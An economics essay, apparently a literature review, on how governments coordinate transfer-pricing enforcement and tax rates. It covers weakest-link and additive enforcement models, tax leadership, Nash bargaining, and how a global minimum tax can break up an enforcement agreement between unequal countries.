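In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to a faulty diagram in the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) showed that the two players' best replies coincide from zero up to the level the less keen player would choose if the other were sure to match it. He took the top of that range as the outcome and wrote that beyond it, one party gains only at the other's expense. The effort level that is best for the two together is also above that range.

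In the tax model, the small country is the less keen player, and the top of the range is an effort of a₂/η, twice what that country would choose alone under addition. When the countries are equal, this is the joint-welfare target, so they can reach it without a binding agreement. When they are unequal, the target is above a₂/η, and the small country loses by moving to it, even if the inequality is slight. The model calculations below use ε = 0.4 and an exact minimum rule, under which both countries make the same effort.

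| Common effort | Small country's net revenue | Large country's net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.237/η (the limit that Hindriks and Nishimura use) | 1.95 | 3.97 |
| 0.376/η (the level the small country likes best) | 2.26 | 5.46 |
| 0.509/η (the joint-welfare target) | 1.97 | 6.31 |

The small country gains 0.02 by accepting the target compared with the first row, but loses 0.28 compared with the second. All three rows are feasible, and the first two are equilibria, so whether the country gains or loses depends on which of those two we think would happen without an agreement.

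In the worst equilibrium, neither country enforces, and tax rates and revenue fall to zero. Compared with that outcome, the small country would accept the target up to an ε of about 0.80, a 90/10 split of profit. Compared with the best equilibrium, it would accept the target only if the two countries were equal. The threshold under an exact minimum rule could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.80, and the figure of 0.409 results from one particular way of approaching the limit. The Cobb–Douglas figure of 0.320 is more reliable. Zero effort by both countries is an equilibrium there too, but if either makes even a small effort, their best replies lead both back up to the positive equilibrium.

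Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, reach a similarly severe conclusion for a much wider class of benefits and costs and any number of players. Like Hirshleifer, they assume that players without an agreement reach the best equilibrium, so identical players need no agreement. Unequal players could gain in total from one, but without payments between them, no agreement that raises the common level is stable, because the least keen player does better outside it. With payments, there is always some agreement that raises the level and leaves everyone at least as well off. At ε = 0.4, the large country gains 0.85 by moving from the small country's favourite level to the target, so it could cover the small country's loss of 0.28 and keep most of the gain. In Caparrós and Finus's model, players who join an agreement then do whatever maximises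 their joint payoff, but two governments would have to make the payment conditional on the effort.

Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that governments would reach the best equilibrium by themselves. In the standard experiment that Caparrós and colleagues build on, eight people each choose a number from 1 to 7, and their earnings depend on their own number and the lowest in the group. Everyone earns 130 if all choose 7 and 70 if all choose 1, but a person who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only 10. All choosing 7 is an equilibrium, and everybody prefers it. Yet in many such experiments, groups have drifted towards low numbers over repeated rounds, as people protect themselves against one cautious member.

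Caparrós and colleagues then let players form a voluntary institution. Those who joined had to confirm their membership after seeing how many others had joined. Each member proposed a number, and the lowest proposal applied to all members, so no member could be outvoted or let down by another. The institution stopped the downward drift and raised the common number, though not all the way to 7. An enforcement treaty that committed both countries to the lower of their two proposals would work in much the same way. Two finance ministries may find it easier to coordinate even without a treaty, because each has only one other party to worry about, while each player in the experiment had seven. But governments, unlike the players, differ in what they want.

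If governments are likely to get stuck at low effort, an agreement under the weakest-link rule could be valuable and easy to keep, provided they don't insist on the full target. The obvious level to agree on is the one the small country likes best. At ε = 0.4, it gives the large country 5.46 of a possible 6.31, and neither country gains by breaking the agreement, even if the game is played only once.

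### Which measures need both countries

How much of this applies to transfer pricing depends on which kind of enforcement governments are trying to tighten. In the 2025 paper, Hindriks and Nishimura sort several of the numbered actions in the OECD and G20's programme against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS) into complements and substitutes. Complements work best when both countries act, while substitutes are actions where one country's effort can stand in for the other's.

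| Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|
| Countering harmful tax practices (Action 5) | Limits on interest deductions (Action 4) |
| Preventing treaty abuse (Action 6) | Transfer-pricing limits (Actions 8–10) |
| Country-by-country reporting (Action 13) | |
| The mutual agreement procedure (Action 14) | |

The complements are the programme's minimum standards, which participating countries commit to carry out. The substitutes are measures that a country can more easily enforce alone. For example, a government doesn't need another country's agreement to stop a firm from deducting excessive interest.

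They also suggest dividing enforcement into information and prosecution. Information is closer to a substitute, because a country's auditors no longer have to collect what the other country sends them. Prosecution is closer to a complement, because shifted profit is easier to uncover and pursue when the other country's tax authority helps.

The two divisions don't match well. Country-by-country reporting plainly concerns information, yet it appears among the complements. In their 2017 paper, Hindriks and Nishimura used the transfer-pricing documents required under the same Action 13 as an example of efforts that add together, but gave the lack of information from the other country as a reason to expect complementarity. They admit in 2025 that it is "not obvious" which case applies in practice, so they study both.

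Part of the difficulty may be that one audit contains both work that needs information from both countries and work that needs it from only one. If two tax authorities each hold half of a firm's records, their information is complementary because the audit needs both halves, but if each holds a copy of the same report, one copy is enough. The second country's consent still matters for changing the taxable profit, however the first country obtained its evidence.

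A government has reason to follow its neighbour's changes in effort only if the two efforts are complements, so one possible test is to look at how authorities react to each other. Hindriks and Nishimura cite Durán-Cabré, Esteller-Moré and Salvadori (2015), who found that Spanish regional governments' audit policies move together. This is weak support for complementarity between countries, because the regions could also be copying each other or responding to the same political pressures.

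The paper itself lists the rules that set transfer prices as substitutes. A country that tightens only its own pricing rules is then closer to the additive model, where countries are most tempted to leave the work to their neighbour and the threshold for the full target is lowest. The weakest-link results apply more naturally after an auditor has challenged a price, when the two tax authorities have to share records and agree on a correction.

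## One country sets its tax rate first

In the additive model, if both governments set their tax rates at the same time, the small country rejects the joint-welfare target once ε passes 0.259. Under what economists call tax leadership, the large country announces its rate first and keeps to it. Both countries then collect more tax, and the small country accepts the target at much higher levels of inequality.

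### How going first raises both rates

When the large country raises its tax rate by one percentage point, the small country raises its own by half a point. The large country can exploit this response if it sets its rate first, but not if both set their rates at the same time, because it then takes the small country's rate as given. When it moves first, each point it adds widens the tax gap by only half a point, so it drives out half as much profit as it would if the small country's rate stayed fixed.

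With the small country's response built in, the large country's revenue is t₁ × [(3 + ε)/4 − t₁/(4E)]. This is highest when t₁ = E(3 + ε)/2, and the small country then sets t₂ = E(5 − ε)/4. The revenues are

E(3 + ε)²/16 for the leader and E(5 − ε)²/32 for the follower.

The leader sets a tax rate 1.5 times as high as it would if both countries chose at the same time, and its tax base is three quarters as large. Its revenue is therefore one eighth higher, whatever the sizes of the two countries. The follower gains more, as these calculations from the model show for ε = 0.4 and E = 0.1.

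| | Rates set together | Large country leads |
|---|---|---|
| Large country's tax rate | 11.3% | 17.0% |
| Small country's tax rate | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Profit shifted (share of total profit) | 13.3% | 27.5% |
| Large country's revenue (share of total profit) | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Small country's revenue (share of total profit) | 3.8% | 6.6% |

The small country can raise its tax rate and still undercut its neighbour by more than before. Firms earn 70 percent of their profit in the large country but now report only 42.5 percent there. When ε is below 0.314, the country that sets its rate first collects less tax than the one that follows.

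Profit shifting doubles, but both treasuries are better off. Anyone who judged tax policy by how much profit firms move abroad would call this a failure.

### Why the small country becomes willing to enforce

The small country still accepts the joint-welfare target only if the large country's stake in enforcement, its revenue per unit of E, is less than 1.41 times its own. Tax leadership matters because it changes the stakes. At ε = 0.4 they are:

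| Tax rates | Large country's stake | Small country's stake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set together | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.71 |
| Large country leads | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| Small country leads | 0.91 | 0.42 | 2.16 |

When the large country sets its tax rate first, most of the new revenue goes to the country that had less reason to enforce. Hindriks and Nishimura find that the threshold rises from 0.259 to 0.654, which corresponds to an 83/17 split of profit before any shifting. The net revenues at ε = 0.4, in units of 1/(32η), are again calculated from the model.

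| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Rates set together, no enforcement agreement | 2.49 | 3.58 |
| Rates set together, joint-welfare target | 1.97 | 6.31 |
| Large country leads, no enforcement agreement | 5.57 | 5.91 |
| Large country leads, joint-welfare target | 6.98 | 8.34 |

Both countries now gain from the target, but each would do better still by leaving the effort to the other, so the game is again a prisoners' dilemma. In the repeated game, the small country needs a discount factor of at least about 0.60 to keep to the agreement, and the large country needs at least about 0.42. Without tax leadership, no discount factor would be high enough to sustain the agreement.

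Tax leadership without any agreement on enforcement (third row) earns the two countries 11.48 units together, compared with 8.28 under the full enforcement target without leadership (second row). This is partly because both governments enforce more when they have more revenue to protect. The small country's enforcement effort rises by about three quarters even when it acts alone.

When the countries are nearly equal in size, the leader is the reluctant party. At ε = 0, moving to the target raises the leader's net revenue only from 4.78 to 4.87, while the follower's rises from 5.96 to 9.57. Because the leader still gains, Hindriks and Nishimura's threshold has no lower limit, but the leader would no longer support the agreement if it were slightly more expensive.

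### When the small country leads

If the small country sets its rate first, the revenues are E(3 − ε)²/16 for the small country and E(5 + ε)²/32 for the large one. The gap between their stakes widens, and the threshold falls to about 0.017. Both countries would accept the joint-welfare target only if they start within a 51/49 split of profit. At ε = 0.4, the small country earns 3.79 units without an agreement but only 1.90 at the target.

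Even without an agreement to tighten transfer-pricing rules, both countries earn more when one sets its tax rate first than when they set rates at the same time. Tax competition weakens whichever country goes first, but both find the full enforcement target attractive only if the large country does.

The two countries are likely to disagree about who should go first. Without an enforcement agreement, the large country earns 6.40 by following and 5.91 by leading. Hindriks and Nishimura find that the large country prefers to lead only when ε is above about 0.662. If the joint-welfare target is the only agreement available, the large country has a further reason to lead, because it earns 8.34 by leading with the agreement and 6.40 by following without one. This reason is weaker if the governments can agree on a more modest target, which both would accept even with the small country leading.

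### Which country would go first

In *International Tax Leadership among Asymmetric Countries*, Hindriks and Nishimura (2014) let the governments choose the order. Each first announces whether it will set its tax rate early or late. If both choose the same time, they set rates together; otherwise, the one that chose early sets its rate first and the other follows. The table gives revenues as percentages of total profit, calculated for ε = 0.4 and E = 0.1, with the large country's first.

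| | Small country early | Small country late |
|---|---|---|
| Large country early | 6.4, 3.8 | 7.2, 6.6 |
| Large country late | 9.1, 4.2 | 6.4, 3.8 |

Each country would most like to set its tax rate second, but would rather go first than have both set their rates at the same time. There are two equilibria, depending on which country goes first, and the risk is that each government waits for the other.

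Hindriks and Nishimura choose between the two equilibria using risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do. In this example, the large country should go early if it is at least 77 percent sure that the small one will wait, and the small country should wait if it sees at least a 14 percent chance that the large one will go early. The opposite arrangement requires more confidence in total, because the small country would have to be 86 percent sure that the large one will wait, and the large country 23 percent sure that the small one will go early. Leadership by the large country is therefore the safer equilibrium, and in this model that holds at every degree of inequality.

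Other models predict the reverse. *Endogenizing Leadership in Tax Competition* (Kempf and Rota Graziosi, 2010) studies countries that compete for capital, such as machines and factories, and finds that it is safer for the smaller or less productive country to set its tax rate first. If the countries are different enough, both prefer this order. The result depends on how the countries differ. In this model, the first unit of capital is equally productive in both, but productivity falls faster in the small country as more capital arrives. If it falls twice as fast there, the large country raises its tax by 0.40 points in response to a one-point rise in the small country, while the small country responds to the same rise in the large country with only 0.25 points. The small country then has more to gain by going first, because its neighbour responds more strongly.

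In *A Note on Equilibrium Leadership in Tax Competition Models* (2014, published in a journal in 2015), Hindriks and Nishimura change this one assumption. They make the first unit of capital more productive in the large country and let productivity fall equally fast in both countries as capital is added. Each country then changes its tax rate by one third of a point for each one-point change in its neighbour's rate, and leadership by the large country becomes the safer equilibrium. They claim only that their version represents market power more naturally, not that it is better.

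For transfer pricing, the prediction that the large country leads has somewhat more support, because both countries respond by the same half point in the profit-shifting model. But the result reverses when one assumption about capital changes, so it is a weak basis for predicting what governments will do. The case for moving in sequence also depends on foreigners owning all the capital, as Hindriks and Nishimura (2015) note in *Equilibrium Leadership in Tax Competition Models with Capital Ownership*. Ogawa (2013) found that governments may set rates at the same time when their own residents own the capital.

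### Whether a leader could keep its rate

A leader has to keep its rate even though it would later like to cut it. In the example with E at 0.1, once the small country has set 11.5 percent, the large country could lower its own rate from 17 to 12.75 percent and raise its revenue from 7.2 to 8.1 percent of total profit. If the small country expects this, it won't set 11.5 percent, and the two end up at the rates they would have chosen simultaneously. Kempf and Rota Graziosi avoid this problem by assuming that each government commits perfectly to its timing.

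The usual reason for having countries choose enforcement before tax rates is that tax rates are easier to change. Tax leadership is hard to reconcile with this reason because it also requires the large country's tax rate to be harder to change than the small country's.

The small country would also have to sign the enforcement agreement before it knew whether the large country would set its tax rate first. Suppose that at ε = 0.4 it makes the effort suited to the large country leading, but the two governments then set their rates together. Its net revenue would be 0.66 units, compared with 2.49 if it had never signed. In the model, the small country can still expect to gain before it signs if the probability that the large country leads is above about 34 percent. This assumes that both governments are risk-neutral, agree on that probability and choose the target that maximises their expected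 joint revenue.

A country can make its tax rate more credible in several ways. Hindriks and Nishimura suggest a "most-favored country tax clause", by analogy with contracts in which a seller promises a customer the lowest price it offers anyone. Such a promise discourages price cuts because the seller must extend them to every customer who holds it. It is less clear what a government would owe, and to whom, if it lowered its corporate tax rate.

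Domestic politics may partly commit a government to its tax rate, even without a clause. Hallerberg and Basinger (1996) studied tax reforms in OECD countries between 1986 and 1990, after the United States had cut its rate. They found that a government's ability to respond depended on how many institutions had to approve the change. A government that needs many approvals will find it harder to break a promise about its tax rate. But if the follower needs many approvals, it may respond too little or too late for the leader to benefit from moving first.

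A group of countries can also lead. *The tax competition game revisited* (2014) reports that this benefits both the group and the countries that follow, and that the group is stable, so no member has a reason to leave.

### Whether countries have followed a leader

The best-known evidence concerns the United States. Altshuler and Goodspeed (2002), in *Follow the Leader?*, estimated how European governments changed their tax rates in response to each other's rates and to American rates. European countries that weren't tax havens responded more to American rates than to their neighbours', but neither they nor the havens responded to American tax changes before 1986, the year of a major American reform. In the published version, Altshuler and Goodspeed (2015) tested whether the United States, Britain or Germany acted as a leader, using data from 1968 to 2008, and found evidence only for the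 United States. Swank (2016), in *Taxing Choices*, also argues that the United States has led tax competition among rich democracies.

Evidence from Europe is mixed on whether small countries set their tax rates first. Devereux and Loretz (2012), in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, reviewed the empirical work and concluded that small countries appear to lead. Kempf and Rota Graziosi's theory also predicts that small countries lead, but they acknowledge that a study they cite, Redoano (2007), found the opposite.

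Leadership is also hard to distinguish from other reasons why countries adopt similar tax policies. Becker and Davies (2013), in *Learning and International Policy Diffusion*, raise the possibility that governments follow each other's tax policies because they learn from them, whereas most earlier work had inferred competition. In the data, a government that copied a neighbour's reform because it seemed to work would look much like one responding competitively to a leader.

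Even if European governments did follow the United States, they followed a tax cut, whereas the leader in the model helps both countries by holding its rate above the level it would otherwise choose. Given the same half-point response, neighbours that follow a country's rate down might also follow it up. But the American record doesn't show that the United States set its rate with this response in mind. In 2018 it looks more like a late follower, since it cut its rate from 35 to 21 percent after many other countries had already cut theirs. According to the magazine Accounting and Business (2018), the average top rate of corporate tax had fallen from 32.2 percent in 2000 to 24.3 percent in 2017, and eight countries cut their rates in 2017 alone.

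The evidence therefore suggests that governments at least sometimes respond to each other's rates in sequence. It gives much less support to the kind of leadership that would raise the threshold to 0.654.

### Going first in enforcement

Governments also tighten enforcement at different times. Chen and Hindriks point out that Finland limited interest deductions in 2013, while France did not have a draft law with similar rules until 2018. Italy's country-by-country reporting rules took effect almost two years before the Czech Republic's. These dates make it doubtful that all governments choose at once, though they don't show that any government was trying to influence another.

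In Chen and Hindriks's model, each government first decides whether to set its enforcement effort early or late, as in the game over tax rates. The two then choose their efforts in that order and set their tax rates together. The joint enforcement level is

E = e₁^α × e₂^(1−α),

where α is between 0 and 1. If country 1 raises its effort by 1 percent, E rises by α percent, and so does each country's revenue. Chen and Hindriks call α the productivity of country 1's enforcement, and 1 − α is the productivity of country 2's. A country can have skilled auditors and still be the less productive one in this sense, for instance if most cases turn on records that the other country holds.

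The two efforts are complements here, so a country that commits to more effort prompts its neighbour to do more too. Both countries prefer that one moves first rather than both moving at the same time, and each would rather follow than lead. If the efforts were additive, the order would make no difference.

Having one country choose its enforcement first brings only a modest gain, so it is a poor substitute for an agreement. In calculations from the model for two equal countries with equally productive enforcement, each country gets 3 units of 1/(32η) when they choose at the same time. If one leads, it makes 24 percent more effort than in the simultaneous case and gets 3.08, while the follower makes 7 percent more and gets 3.46. Each would get 4 at the joint-welfare target.

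Chen and Hindriks find that the safer equilibrium is the one in which the country with less productive enforcement leads. Suppose α is 0.25, so country 1 is the less productive. When country 1 leads and raises its effort by 1 percent, country 2 raises its own by 0.2 percent, which adds 0.15 percent to country 1's revenue. When country 2 leads, country 1 responds with a 0.43 percent increase, but this adds only 0.11 percent to country 2's revenue because country 1's effort is less productive. Country 1 therefore loses more if the two fail to move in sequence, which makes it the more natural leader.

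Market size has no effect on this choice, so the large country could lead in taxes and the small one in enforcement. Chen and Hindriks show that their results on enforcement still hold when the large country also sets its tax rate first. If the two countries are equally productive, the model doesn't predict who leads. Nobody has yet measured these productivities well enough to tell which of two real countries is less productive.

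How far the argument applies to transfer pricing depends on whether countries' pricing rules are complements. Chen and Hindriks cite research showing that countries tighten their rules in response to tighter rules elsewhere, but this research, like the Spanish audit evidence, is only weak support for complementarity. If the rules are substitutes, as Hindriks and Nishimura (2025) classify them, a government gains nothing by setting them first and would have to lead on something like information exchange instead.

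### Bargaining over enforcement effort

Moving in sequence still leaves both countries with too little enforcement, so Chen and Hindriks also consider an agreement. Their agreement differs from the joint-welfare target. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which is the pair of efforts that maximises

(country 1's gain) × (country 2's gain),

where each gain is the country's net revenue under the agreement minus what it would earn without one. Both gains have to be positive, so the solution leaves both countries better off by construction. Under the joint-welfare target, by contrast, a large gain for one country can outweigh a loss for the other.

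Applying the same rule to the additive model at ε = 0.4, with tax rates set together, shows how much the two agreements differ. The figures below are calculated from the model, with efforts and E in units of 1/η and net revenues in units of 1/(32η).

| | No agreement | Joint-welfare target | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country's effort | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Small country's effort | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
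| Joint enforcement level | 0.254 | 0.509 | 0.501 |
| Large country's net revenue | 3.58 | 6.31 | 4.73 |
| Small country's net revenue | 2.49 | 1.97 | 3.30 |

Bargaining produces almost as much enforcement as the target, and the two countries' combined net revenue is only 3 percent lower. The main change is that the large country does more of the enforcement. Most of the small country's objection to the target is therefore to making the same effort as a neighbour with much more at stake.

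The Nash bargaining solution is also easier to sustain than the joint-welfare target. In the additive model, each country needs a discount factor of at least one half to keep to the bargaining solution, however unequal the two are. Under the joint-welfare target, the small country needs a higher discount factor as inequality grows.

In Chen and Hindriks's own version, the two countries' efforts are complements, and the less productive country moves first if there is no agreement. They prove that bargaining raises both countries' enforcement, tax rates and net revenue above what they would be without an agreement. The less productive country gains more in percentage terms, because its partner's extra effort raises E more than its own does.

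The solution gives the two countries equal bargaining power, on the grounds that either can walk away and still earn what it would without an agreement. A large country with other favours to offer or withhold, such as access to its market, might get a better deal. The solution also requires each government to know what the other would earn without an agreement. A government could reduce the contribution required of it by persuading the other that it would do well alone.

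## Adding an agreement on tax rates

Governments can also agree on tax rates. The best-known agreement is the global minimum tax, under which large multinationals are supposed to pay at least 15 percent wherever they report profit. If a country charges less, another country can collect the difference. The low-tax country would then give up revenue without becoming more attractive to firms, so it does better to charge the minimum itself.

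Hindriks and Nishimura (2025, published in *International Tax and Public Finance* in February 2026) show that a minimum tax can break up an agreement on enforcement, even though a minimum rate and strict enforcement both weaken tax competition.

### A minimum tax with enforcement held fixed

Their minimum lies between the rates that the two countries would choose without it:

minimum = λ × t₁ + (1 − λ) × t₂

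The minimum tax rate depends on a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At 0 the minimum equals the small country's original rate and changes nothing, and at 1 it equals the large country's original rate. The small country raises its rate to the minimum, and the large country raises its own by half as much. These are calculations from the model for ε = 0.4 and E = 0.1.

| | No minimum | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
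|---|---|---|---|
| Small country's tax rate | 8.7% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Large country's tax rate | 11.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| Profit shifted (share of total profit) | 13.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Small country's revenue (share of total profit) | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Large country's revenue (share of total profit) | 6.4% | 7.2% | 8.0% |

Both countries gain from the minimum tax rate. The small country loses half of its inflow at λ = 1, but it taxes what remains at a higher rate, and its neighbour's tax increase limits the loss. The minimum has much the same effect as if the small country had set its tax rate first and could not change it.

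With enforcement fixed, both countries gain at every λ between 0 and 1. When the countries are very unequal (ε above 0.6), the small country's revenue peaks before λ reaches 1, so it would prefer a lower minimum than its neighbour would. Hebous and Keen (2023) had already found that a minimum tax can benefit both sides. Hindriks and Nishimura leave the firms' owners out of the calculation, which they say is "deliberately twisted" in the minimum's favour. Any harm the minimum does to governments must therefore come through its effect on enforcement.

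### Why the small country may leave the enforcement agreement

A minimum tax raises what each country gains from an extra unit of enforcement, but it raises the large country's gain faster. The joint-welfare target requires equal effort from both countries, and that effort depends on the sum of their gains. The small country therefore has to increase its effort as much as the large country does, even though its own gain grows more slowly.

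In one example, ε = 0.23, so 61.5 percent of profit starts in the large country, and the two countries' efforts simply add up. Without a minimum, moving to the target costs the small country 1.34 units of 1/(32η), net of the revenue from its own extra effort. It gains 1.45 units from its neighbour's extra effort, so it accepts. As the minimum rises, the cost grows faster than the benefit, and both reach 1.59 units at λ of about 0.59. Above that level, the small country does better by returning to the effort it would choose alone.

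The large country can't prevent this. The joint enforcement level falls by half, and tax rates fall with it. Hindriks and Nishimura use this case to illustrate the breakdown. The net revenues below are calculated from their formulas.

| | No minimum | Just below the critical minimum | Just above it | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement agreement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Large country's net revenue | 5.28 | 6.21 | 3.83 | 4.19 |
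| Small country's net revenue | 2.81 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.26 |

A moderate minimum tax rate helps both countries. But once the minimum passes the critical level, the large country earns only 3.83, 27 percent less than with no minimum. Raising the minimum further recovers only a small part of the loss. The small country never loses, because it leaves the agreement only when it does better by leaving.

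At ε = 0.25 the critical λ is only 0.19. With enforcement held fixed, that corresponds to raising the small country's rate by about 3.5 percent, for example from 15 to 15.5 percent.

Whether a breakdown is possible depends on how unequal the countries are. Complementarity raises the thresholds, as it does without a minimum. The 0.26 in the first column of the Cobb–Douglas row is calculated from the model; the other thresholds come from Hindriks and Nishimura.

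| How efforts combine | Agreement survives any minimum up to λ = 1 | A high minimum breaks it | Small country rejects the target even without a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | ε below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.26 | above 0.26 |
| Cobb–Douglas | ε below 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.32 | above 0.32 |
| Weakest-link limit | ε below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.41 | above 0.41 |

The middle range is narrow. Under addition, it covers pairs whose profits start between about 60/40 and 63/37. More unequal pairs could not agree on the full target even without the minimum, so the minimum benefits both countries. In the 2021 version of the paper, Hindriks and Nishimura let the minimum rise until both countries charge the same rate, and the lower end of the range falls to 0.17 under addition, 0.21 under Cobb–Douglas and 0.27 under the weakest link.

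The narrow range understates the problem in one respect, because it comes from a game the governments play only once. In the repeated game, the minimum makes it harder to hold the small country to the agreement, even where that country still prefers the target to no agreement. At ε = 0.2, a minimum at λ = 1 raises the discount factor the small country needs to keep the agreement from 0.85 to 0.97. If its treasury borrows at 5 percent, which implies a discount factor of about 0.95, it would keep the agreement only without the minimum.

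### How avoidable the breakdown is

No country in the model chooses the minimum tax rate. If a large country could set it and foresaw the breakdown, it would set the rate just below the critical level and keep its 6.21 units. The risk of breakdown is greater when many countries agree on one rate, because a rate that suits most pairs of countries may be too high for some.

The governments could also agree on slightly less enforcement than the target. At ε = 0.23 and λ = 1, the small country would still accept any agreement that moves both countries' efforts less than about 94 percent of the way from the levels they would choose alone to the target. If both go 90 percent of the way, the large country earns 6.71 and the small one 3.32, both more than in any column of the table above. Paying the small country just over 0.1 units would also get it to accept the full target. The agreement therefore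 breaks down only if the governments insist on the full target and refuse to make that payment.

A more serious doubt is that the minimum tax rate is an average of rates proportional to E, so it falls when enforcement falls. Hindriks and Nishimura defended this in 2021 as natural, since governments commit to enforcement first, but a minimum fixed by law at 15 percent would not fall with enforcement.

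Keeping the minimum fixed after a breakdown can reverse the result. At ε = 0.23 and η = 3, the critical minimum is 18.2 percent while the agreement holds, and a breakdown cuts it to 9.1 percent. If it stayed at 18.2 percent instead, the small country couldn't go lower, and with so little enforcement the large country wouldn't want to go higher. Both would charge the same rate, so firms would have no reason to shift profit and governments would have no reason to pay for enforcement. The large country would earn 10.7 units and the small one 6.7, far more than under the agreement. With only two countries, a high enough fixed minimum makes the enforcement agreement unnecessary.

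### A tax haven outside the minimum

That escape depends on firms having nowhere else to send their profit. Hindriks and Nishimura add a third country, a haven that charges no tax, doesn't enforce transfer-pricing rules and isn't part of the agreement on a minimum tax rate. Firms can then shift profit to the haven from either of the other two countries, as well as from the large country to the small one.

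At the same joint level of enforcement, two equal countries set tax rates at a third of what they would be without the haven. The two countries and the haven each get a third of the total profit. A minimum tax raises rates in both countries, which makes the haven more attractive and increases its share from 1/3 to 1/3 + λε/4. If enforcement disappeared while a fixed minimum held up tax rates, firms could move all their profit to the haven at almost no cost.

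Hindriks and Nishimura report that a minimum set too high still breaks up the enforcement agreement. Based on calculations from their formulas, assuming that efforts add up, this happens when ε is between about 0.12 and 0.14. Above 0.144, the small country rejects the full target even without a minimum. When there is no haven, that threshold is 0.259. The haven lowers the average tax rate of the other two countries by two thirds but narrows the gap between their rates by only 40 percent, so their stakes differ more in relative terms.

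The haven also weakens the case for the minimum when enforcement is fixed. At ε = 0.2, a minimum at λ = 1 lowers the small country's revenue by about 3 percent, because too much profit leaves.

### Why Chen and Hindriks find no breakdown

Chen and Hindriks study the same kind of minimum and prove that it raises both countries' enforcement, tax rates and net revenue, whether or not the countries cooperate on enforcement. They use the same formulas for revenue at a given E, so the minimum has the same direct effect in both papers, but their conclusions about what happens to the agreement differ.

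Besides unequal productivity and a first mover if talks fail, Chen and Hindriks's model has efforts that multiply and Nash bargaining in place of the joint-welfare target. Multiplication can't explain the difference, since Hindriks and Nishimura find a breakdown in their Cobb–Douglas case too. To isolate the type of agreement, we can put Nash bargaining into the additive model and leave everything else as Hindriks and Nishimura have it, with equal productivity and simultaneous choices. Each country's gain from the bargain then rises with both stakes, and so does its fallback. The minimum raises both stakes, so both countries must benefit. At ε = 0.23, these are the calculated net revenues:

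| | No minimum | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large country, Nash bargaining | 4.42 | 5.57 |
| Small country, Nash bargaining | 3.60 | 4.33 |

Replacing the joint-welfare target with bargaining is therefore enough to prevent the breakdown. When the minimum tax rate changes the countries' stakes, bargaining countries adjust their efforts so that both still gain, whereas the joint-welfare target continues to require equal efforts. The large country even earns more from bargaining with a minimum rate (5.57) than from the full joint-welfare target without one (5.28).

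Which result is more useful depends on how governments write enforcement agreements. Under the OECD's minimum standards, every participating country has broadly the same obligations, which looks more like the equal-effort target. A treaty between two neighbours can set different obligations for each, and they can renegotiate it when tax rates change. The risk that Hindriks and Nishimura describe therefore seems more relevant to common standards than to bilateral deals.

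### When stricter pricing rules weaken a tax agreement

Enforcement can also influence tax rates. Eggert, Heitzmann and Schjelderup (2017), in *Partial Tax Coordination and Profit Shifting of Multinational Firms*, consider three countries that agree to charge one common rate and a multinational with an affiliate in each. Shifting profit x between any two countries costs the firm rx²/2, where r is the stringency of the transfer-pricing rule.

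The countries meet repeatedly, and if one departs from the common rate, all three return to tax competition for good. A country keeps to the agreement if its discount factor is at least

(D − C) / (D − N),

where C is its yearly revenue under the agreement, D its revenue in the year it deviates, and N its revenue under tax competition.

Stricter rules leave C unchanged, because firms shift no profit when all rates are equal. They raise N, because competing governments can set higher tax rates when profit is harder to move. Competition is the punishment for breaking the agreement, so a higher N makes the punishment milder. D can also rise if the common rate is low, because a country that deviates then does best by raising its rate, and stricter rules reduce the profit that leaves when it does.

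An example calculated from the model shows how large the effect can be. Half of all profit starts in one large country and a quarter in each of two small ones. With r = 1, competition leads to a tax rate of 20 percent in the large country and 15 percent in the small ones. The three countries agree on a common rate of 20 percent, then make the rule 10 percent stricter without changing that rate. Revenues are percentages of total profit.

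| | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large country: agreement, deviation, competition | 10.00, 10.13, 8.00 | 10.00, 10.26, 8.80 |
| Discount factor it needs | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Each small country: agreement, deviation, competition | 5.00, 5.28, 4.50 | 5.00, 5.18, 4.95 |
| Discount factor it needs | 0.36 | 0.78 |

The explanation that Eggert and colleagues give fits the large country, whose best deviation is to raise its tax rate, which becomes more profitable. A small country would deviate by cutting its rate, which is now less profitable. But competition has become almost as good for it as the agreement, so it would lose little if the agreement broke down. If the rule became more than about 11 percent stricter, the small countries would prefer competition to the agreement.

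The result holds only if the countries differ. If all three were identical, raising the tax would be the best deviation only from a common rate below the competitive one, and none of them would sign an agreement at that rate. For any common rate they would accept, stricter rules make the agreement easier to keep. For example, if the common rate is twice the competitive one, making the rules 10 percent stricter lowers the required discount factor from 0.20 to 0.17.

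This result also depends on keeping the common rate unchanged. If the three countries in the example raised it from 20 to 22 percent when they tightened the rule, every revenue in the table would rise by 10 percent and the discount factors wouldn't change. Governments that tighten transfer-pricing rules can therefore protect a tax agreement by renegotiating its rate, although that may be hard if the agreement took years to negotiate.

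### The 15 percent minimum in late 2026

More than 60 countries and territories had adopted the global minimum tax by mid-July 2026, and the OECD estimated that it had raised government revenue by €79 billion to €109 billion (Reuters, *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*). The OECD's (2026) analysis of the tax's first year found signs that effective tax rates rose for the multinationals covered by the rules compared with those outside them. It found no statistically significant fall in the covered firms' investment or employment. These results don't show whether any country has reduced its enforcement.

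The country where a firm reports its profit can charge the top-up through a domestic minimum tax. If it doesn't, the rules let the parent company's country collect the difference, or failing that, other countries where the group operates. On 5 January 2026, the countries negotiating the rules adopted a "side-by-side" package meant to let the minimum co-exist with the American tax system (gov.ie, *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement*, 2026). From 2026, the package offers groups with an American parent relief from top-ups under the two rules that let other countries collect the difference. These groups still owe domestic top-up taxes where they report profit (RSM, *After the Side-by-Side Package*, 2026). The OECD has promised to review the system by 2029, which could lead to changes, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

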